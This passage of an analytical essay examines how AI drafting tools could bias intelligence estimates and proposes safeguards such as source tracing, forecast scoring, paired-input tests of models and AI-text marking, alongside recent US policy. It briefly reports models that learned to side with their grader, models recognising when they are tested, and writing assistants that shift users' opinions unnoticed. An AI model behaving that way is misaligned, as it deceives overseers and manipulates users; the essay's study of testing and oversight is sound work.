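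The way a model presents its answer can also affect whether people notice its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when a model was wrong, people who saw its judgement, reasoning and evidence did worse than people who had no help. The loss was smaller and not statistically significant when people saw no judgement from the model. A fluent explanation can make a wrong judgement more convincing, even though it makes a correct one easier to check.

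### When there is no single mistake to find

In most of these experiments, someone could in principle have pointed to the error, such as a hostile aircraft labelled friendly, but a draft that slightly overstates the threat throughout has no single error to point to. Studies of AI writing assistants come closer to this second case, though their participants were mostly ordinary users writing about social questions.

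*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards the side the assistant favoured, and most did not notice the bias or its effect on them. The effect was stronger than when people read the same suggestions as ordinary text. Even people who used none of the suggested words shifted, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. An analyst who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft might therefore still move towards the draft's position.

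In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students who wrote career advice with a gender-biased assistant were nearly four times as likely to recommend a stereotypical job as those who used a neutral one. Yet they rated the AI's influence on their recommendations slightly lower than the comparison group did, at 3.50 against 3.71 on a five-point scale. The gap is too small to show that they felt less influenced, but they were not aware of being more influenced. An agency would therefore learn very little by asking analysts whether a model has affected their judgement. Investigators had a similar problem when they asked Iraq analysts about political pressure.

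Warnings have had mixed results. In the experiments on public issues, they did not reduce the shift in opinions, whether people received them before or after using the assistant. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited AI-written versions of their paragraphs only about 23 percent of the time, and telling them that AI might distort their views made no reliable difference. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted when they classified images of tissue samples. Perhaps warnings work better when people have something definite to check, in which case they would help an analyst counting missile transporters more than one judging what a rival's leaders want.

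Bias doesn't always spread from a model to the people who use it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. They could barely tell the two sets apart, and found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This evidence is useful because it comes from real clinics, where doctors saw the patients in person. But the chatbot's reports contained no planted errors, so there may have been little bias to pass on.

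### Why a model may be easier to test than a person

Nearly all these experiments measure how well people notice a machine's errors while doing their ordinary work. They don't show that people are better at noticing a colleague's errors, and the cadets responded to human and AI advice in almost the same way. An agency that deliberately looks for bias can also test a model in ways that it can't test a person.

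The agency can run the same reports through the model thousands of times, changing only the country's name. Suppose the model's probabilities have a standard deviation of ten percentage points from one run to the next. To detect a five-point difference, the agency would need about 63 runs with each name, using the same statistical standard as in the example of 700 forecasts. It would not have to wait for any events, because it would be comparing the model's estimates with each other.

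As with the nuclear benchmark, a difference between countries is not necessarily a bias, so someone still has to decide how much the name should matter. The method also detects only the biases that somebody thinks to look for. If a model overstates every country's missile force equally, changing the name will not reveal the error.

Invented data can help with this second problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave models synthetic data with a known answer built in, then tested whether they reached that answer and whether they kept to it under pressure. It treats these as separate qualities because a model can be able to find the answer and still let something other than evidence change its conclusion. An agency could run a similar test with an imaginary rival whose number of missiles it had set in advance. A model that does well on invented reports might still do worse on real ones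 about a country that appears throughout its training data.

Such tests have become cheap. Gao and Xiao's 150-agent experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the human study it followed had used 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. They then built a system of AI agents to find the hidden choices in ten published business and economics papers, at a median cost of $56 a paper. The system reran each analysis with other defensible methods. The choices most likely to overturn a conclusion were largely missing from the published text, and in five of the papers, the data did not support the claim that the results were robust. AI can therefore expose unstated assumptions in human work as well. However, these papers came with data and code, which few threat estimates could provide.

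A model can also leave a better record of its work than an analyst does. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the most important parts of an analyst's reasoning, such as the explanations she rejected, are usually lost once she finishes the document. AI tools could keep a searchable log of each step. In the invented missile depot example, a reviewer could use the log to find when "may be getting" became "is due to get" and check whether the same change appeared in other reports. But a log is useful only if somebody reads it, and a record of what a model read and wrote doesn't always show why it reached its conclusion.

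The Energy Department's analysts knew that contradicting the case for war in 2002 might be unwelcome. A model has no career to protect and no reason to resent an auditor, but training can create other pressures, as suggested by the versions of o3 that learned to side with their grader. Models also sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so an agency would have to make its tests look like ordinary work.

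On present evidence, drift from a single widely used model would probably be more consistent than drift among many analysts. Whether it would also be harder to notice depends largely on whether anyone tests for it. Regular testing might reveal a bias of five percentage points within days, but an agency that relied on analysts to notice the bias might never find it. To test an old estimate, the agency would need to have kept the exact model, instructions and documents used to produce it.

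## Safeguards that the cases suggest

### Tracing judgements and recalling bad reports

When an agency learns that a source lied, it has to find every judgement that relied on him. In the Iraq case, the Pentagon's human intelligence service warned colleagues about a fabricator but left his report in circulation. The commission concluded in *Case Study* that the agencies could have avoided this if they had all been required to recall or reissue such reports.

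American analysts already have to show which sources support a judgement. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires nearly every version of a finished product to carry sourcing information, including numbered endnotes. A recall has to work in the other direction, from a source to every digest, assessment and briefing that used his reporting, so the agency also needs an index of where each report went. Each source needs a code that stays the same across reports and agencies without revealing who he is.

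The code matters because a partial recall can leave an estimate almost unchanged. Suppose an estimate rests on five reports, three from one man and two from a woman. Each person's account, taken as a whole, is three times as likely if the judgement is true as if it is false. An analyst who starts at even odds should be 90 percent sure, and should fall to 75 percent if the man turns out to be a fabricator. If she mistakes the five reports for five sources of the same strength, she will be over 99 percent sure, and still almost 99 percent sure after one report is withdrawn.

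AI could build such an index with little effort, if its own drafts are traceable. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) argued that a drafting tool must cite its source documents and keep their facts separate from its own descriptions. In his example, a surveillance team sees a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. A report that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces those facts with a judgement.

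Records also have to last long enough for errors to be found. ICS 206-01, a standard first issued in 2017 and substantially updated in December 2024, governs how analysts cite public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research, it requires them to keep, for at least a year, fast-changing sources that shaped a product's conclusions. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports 19 months after the October 2002 estimate. His reports were secret, so this rule would not have covered them, but a false web page could easily take as long to expose.

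### Writing down what would change the judgement

Under ICD 203, analysts should, where appropriate, identify indicators that would alter their judgements. These are most useful if analysts choose them before the evidence arrives and include a date and an honest estimate of how likely collectors are to see each one.

In the invented missile case, the analyst might put the chance of expansion at 60 percent. She expects a growing force to need new storage sheds. She thinks satellites have a 70 percent chance of spotting some by June if the force is expanding, and a 20 percent chance if the rival is only replacing old transporters. She should raise her estimate to 84 percent if satellites spot sheds by then and lower it to 36 percent if they don't. Writing these numbers down in January will make it harder for her to decide in June that the missing sheds must be well hidden.

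The support for this practice comes from historical cases, not experiments. In 1960 the CIA's Roland Inlow did something similar when he worked out how many construction workers a force of 500 missiles would need. The agency's nuclear analysts on Iraq would have accepted only a very well-placed source, so they had in effect set a test that almost no evidence could meet.

A test also fails if nobody can see the result. In 1984 the American agencies dismissed the Soviet war scare partly because they saw no sign that Soviet forces as a whole were preparing for combat. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that analysts had apparently assumed that readiness was unchanged in units they had no information about.

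### Keeping dissent when a model writes the draft

A model that merges several agencies' contributions into one readable text may obscure the disagreement that readers most need to see. To prevent this, each dissenting agency could write its own paragraph, which the model may copy but not edit. Software could check that the paragraph appears in every version, including the summary and the briefer's notes. Agencies that agree should also each name their main evidence. In the case of Iraq's nuclear program, this would have shown readers that the agencies in the majority agreed on a conclusion but rejected each other's reasons for it.

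These steps protect only the dissents that people are willing to write. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, fired the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) says the council had reportedly contradicted the administration's account of the Venezuelan government's links to a criminal gang. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts were hesitant to write on controversial topics (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) makes the same charge about firings and the loss of security clearances. Himes and Curlee are critics of the administration, and hesitation is hard to measure, but analysts don't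 need many examples to learn what is risky.

### Scoring old forecasts

The best model for scoring comes from Canada. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, a 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, compared the probabilities given in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their calibration, or the match between stated probabilities and how often events occurred, was also very good. When their probabilities were off, they had mostly been too cautious, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel has tracked later Canadian forecasts, with broadly similar results.

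This encouraging result shows that an intelligence service can measure the accuracy of its forecasts. But an agency that reacted to such a result by telling all its analysts to be bolder would have made the October 2002 estimate worse. Averages can also hide errors about a particular subject. A set of 1,514 forecasts is about twice what an agency needs to detect a uniform bias of five percentage points, but if only 30 of them concern one rival's missiles, a serious error about that rival could go unnoticed.

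Scoring can also change what analysts write. Analysts judged on accuracy can improve their scores by forecasting that quiet countries will stay quiet, so someone else should choose at least some of the questions. Forecasts also need numbers, because a term such as "likely" is too vague to score precisely.

### Collection that can contradict the estimate

Independent collection has the best record of any safeguard discussed here. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap, and a search on the ground corrected the error about Iraq. But it works only if collectors also look in places the estimate gives them no reason to check. The KGB asked its officers for signs of war, and American satellites took more pictures of suspicious Iraqi depots just before analysts noticed more trucks there. An agency could guard against this bias by photographing a random set of ordinary depots as often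 as the suspected ones. If the trucks are equally common at both, they are very weak evidence for the suspicion.

Officials can also dismiss contrary information that reaches them. In 1984 the British ambassador in Washington raised the war scare with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. The department's intelligence bureau had given Eagleburger a sceptical version of events. The officer who briefed him later told the Board that it was designed to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office just wanted President Reagan to tone down his rhetoric.

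In 1990, as the Eastern bloc was opening up, the Board recommended that the government check its estimates by interviewing past and present Soviet and East European officials about what they had really feared. Such interviews are an easy way to learn what the other side believed, though former officials may shade their answers to protect their reputations.

### Weighing the cost of being wrong

The Board proposed weighing harm as well as likelihood through a method it called comparative risk assessment. On the most serious questions, analysts would set out every major interpretation of the evidence in full and weigh each one by its probability and by the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

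It suggested three interpretations of the war scare. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to slow the American military buildup. They might have been exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle or to excuse a weak economy. Or they might really have believed that the United States was seeking the superiority needed for a first strike. The figures below are invented, and the harm is on an arbitrary scale.

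| Interpretation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 55% | 2 | 1.1 |
| Internal politics | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Genuine fear | 15% | 100 | 15 |

If an estimate reported only the most likely interpretation, the president would read that the war talk was propaganda. The last column suggests that he should worry most about the least likely interpretation, genuine fear, and this would hold even if analysts cut its probability to 2 percent and gave the difference to propaganda.

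This is also the method's main weakness, since anyone who makes the harm large enough can push a remote possibility to the top. Writing the two numbers separately helps, because a reader can accept one and dispute the other. Under the Board's scheme, the analysts who quietly leaned towards the worst case on Iraq to protect American troops would have had to put that concern in the harm column and leave the probability alone. They would also have had to list the possibility that Iraq had no weapons, with an unnecessary war as the harm from wrongly rejecting it.

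It isn't obvious who should fill in the harm column. Analysts can judge what a rival may be doing, but the harm depends on how their own government responds, which policymakers usually decide.

Under comparative risk assessment, the same analysts have to make the best case for each interpretation and admit that they don't know which is right. The Board insisted that it was not asking for "competitive analyses" or more dissenting opinions. Although it had pressed for the Team B exercise 14 years earlier, it now wrote that an estimate was not the product of a "governmental debating society" in which institutional rivals showed off their advocacy. Two teams of advocates each try to win with a single strong conclusion, and the Board thought the search for such a conclusion was the problem. That search encouraged analysts to expect that tomorrow would be like today and that adversaries thought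 as they did. The Board doubted that any reorganisation would get analysts to work this way, and thought they would do so only if policymakers refused to accept anything less.

### Checks on the models themselves

In a paired-input test, an agency changes one thing in a set of reports and compares the model's answers. Swapping country names can't expose a model that exaggerates every country's forces, but reversing the evidence might. For example, one version could say that a railway siding has grown by 200 metres and the other that it has shrunk by 200. If the first raises the model's estimate by ten points and the second lowers it by two, the model may be giving too little weight to reassuring evidence. Someone still has to judge how much each report should count, since a longer siding could be stronger evidence of growth than a shorter one is of decline.

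Marking AI-written text lets readers judge it accordingly and lets a search tool leave it out when counting evidence. The tool could still show an analyst an AI digest, but it would link the digest to the clerk's original report and count the two as one. Marking fails if someone copies a paragraph without its mark, or if an officer reads the digest and repeats it in her own memo. Readers will also stop noticing the mark if nearly every document carries it.

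An agency could also choose one question in ten at random and give it to two teams, only one of which uses AI. The other team would need the original reports, since AI translations and digests could introduce the same bias. If the two teams' estimates typically differed by about 15 points in either direction, 40 such pairs would probably be enough to detect an average difference of seven points in one direction. The comparison can't show which team is right, but it would help show whether the model is shifting the estimates, and it would keep some analysts in practice at working without AI.

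Comparing several models is more useful for finding disagreement than for confirming an answer, because their errors are correlated. In the earlier example, two models were each right 80 percent of the time. On 20 percent of questions only one of them was wrong, and on another 4 percent both were wrong but gave different answers. Sending those 24 percent to an analyst would flag 70 percent of the first model's errors. The other 30 percent would be missed because both models gave the same wrong answer. A third model would catch some of these, but probably not many if it had learned from much the same text.

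### What American rules require

The most specific rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the outgoing director of national intelligence signed three days before the Biden administration ended. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operations prevent it. They must audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected changes in performance and keep its inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable. Staff remain accountable for their analysis and must be able to challenge or reject a model's recommendations. Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, so this rule would not require an analyst who lawfully used one to mark the result.

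ICS 206-01 fills part of that gap by setting out how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems, as Federal News Network reported. ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology, and McMahon wanted it updated to make clear that the human analyst is responsible for the judgement.

Part of ICD 505 now has an uncertain basis because its minimum risk practices come from NSM-25, a Biden memorandum. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and "associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not name ICD 505. The directive's marking and audit rules don't depend on NSM-25, so they are more likely to survive. NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days (early September) and standard testing methods within 120 (early October). Some of the resulting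 policy and methods may stay secret.

The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up AI adoption. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSM-25 as a burden on adoption, while EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But the memorandum also requires that no supplier be able to materially change a model that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help with drift, because an agency has to know about a new version before it can repeat its tests.

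Congress has written some of these duties into law, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal. The U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires guidelines for monitoring, auditing and retiring models. Since December 2025, intelligence agencies have also had to track how well their AI performs, and the intelligence community's chief AI officer has had to set testing standards. The law lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples of what to test, but not summarising or drafting, where a small change of wording can do the most damage. Neither the statute, ICD 505 nor the June memorandum specifically requires paired-input tests or comparison with analysis done without AI.

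### Who decides what counts as bias

On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the board that wrote the 1990 report, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of products from the past decade. An internal review under the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards, and the CIA said they had also failed to be independent of political considerations.

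The CIA released redacted versions of three of the retracted reports: a Biden-era report on women's role in white violent extremism, an Obama-era report on pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and a report from the first Trump administration on contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the retraction and said he had complained for years that such reports contained no intelligence.

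His Democratic counterpart, Mark Warner, objected to who had made the judgement. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), he said that intelligence professionals should decide such questions and that a politically appointed board appeared to be dictating what analysis was acceptable. Stabile notes that the board includes Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on election interference. Stabile also reports that former officials who read the three products found no bias or poor tradecraft.

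Stabile also defends the extremism report on its merits. In 2021 the CIA's analysts judged that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 an American court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had done both for a violent white supremacist network, to 30 years in prison. Her case supports the report, but one case can't establish a trend. Accuracy also doesn't fully answer Ratcliffe's complaint, because analysts can describe a subject correctly and still have chosen it to please an administration. The former officials thought the reports simply reflected the priorities of past governments, which could mean either normal service to policymakers or the fault Ratcliffe alleged.

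Outsiders can't settle the matter, because 16 of the 19 products remain secret and the CIA did not say in its announcement which standard each of the other three had broken. The process could also be slanted even if every retraction was justified. If half of 100 estimates are ten points too high and half are ten points too low, they have no overall lean. If reviewers who dislike alarming estimates then correct 25 of the high ones and leave the low ones alone, each correction is right, but the 100 estimates are now 2.5 points too low on average.

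A review could avoid this by selecting products at random and setting its criteria before anyone reads the products. Reviewers who did not know which administration had commissioned a product would find it harder to favour their own side. They should include people who expect to find opposite errors, which the organisers of the 1976 exercise did not arrange. The agency would then publish the specific fault in each product, the authors' reply, and the number of corrections in each direction. Full secrecy would prevent some of this, but congressional committees could still see a lopsided pattern in a classified tally.

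All of these safeguards depend on officials who want an honest result. Congress required the agencies to set analytic standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the failure over Iraq. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports that critics say the president is dismantling much of what was built after the attacks.

A slanted review could also affect the agencies' AI. If an agency trained a model on its corrected archive, the model could learn which conclusions reviewers tended to withdraw. In December 2025, Congress specified that its new testing provisions do not authorise officials to make a supplier alter a model to favour a viewpoint. But an agency could get a similar result by training a model on its own archive, without asking a supplier to alter it.
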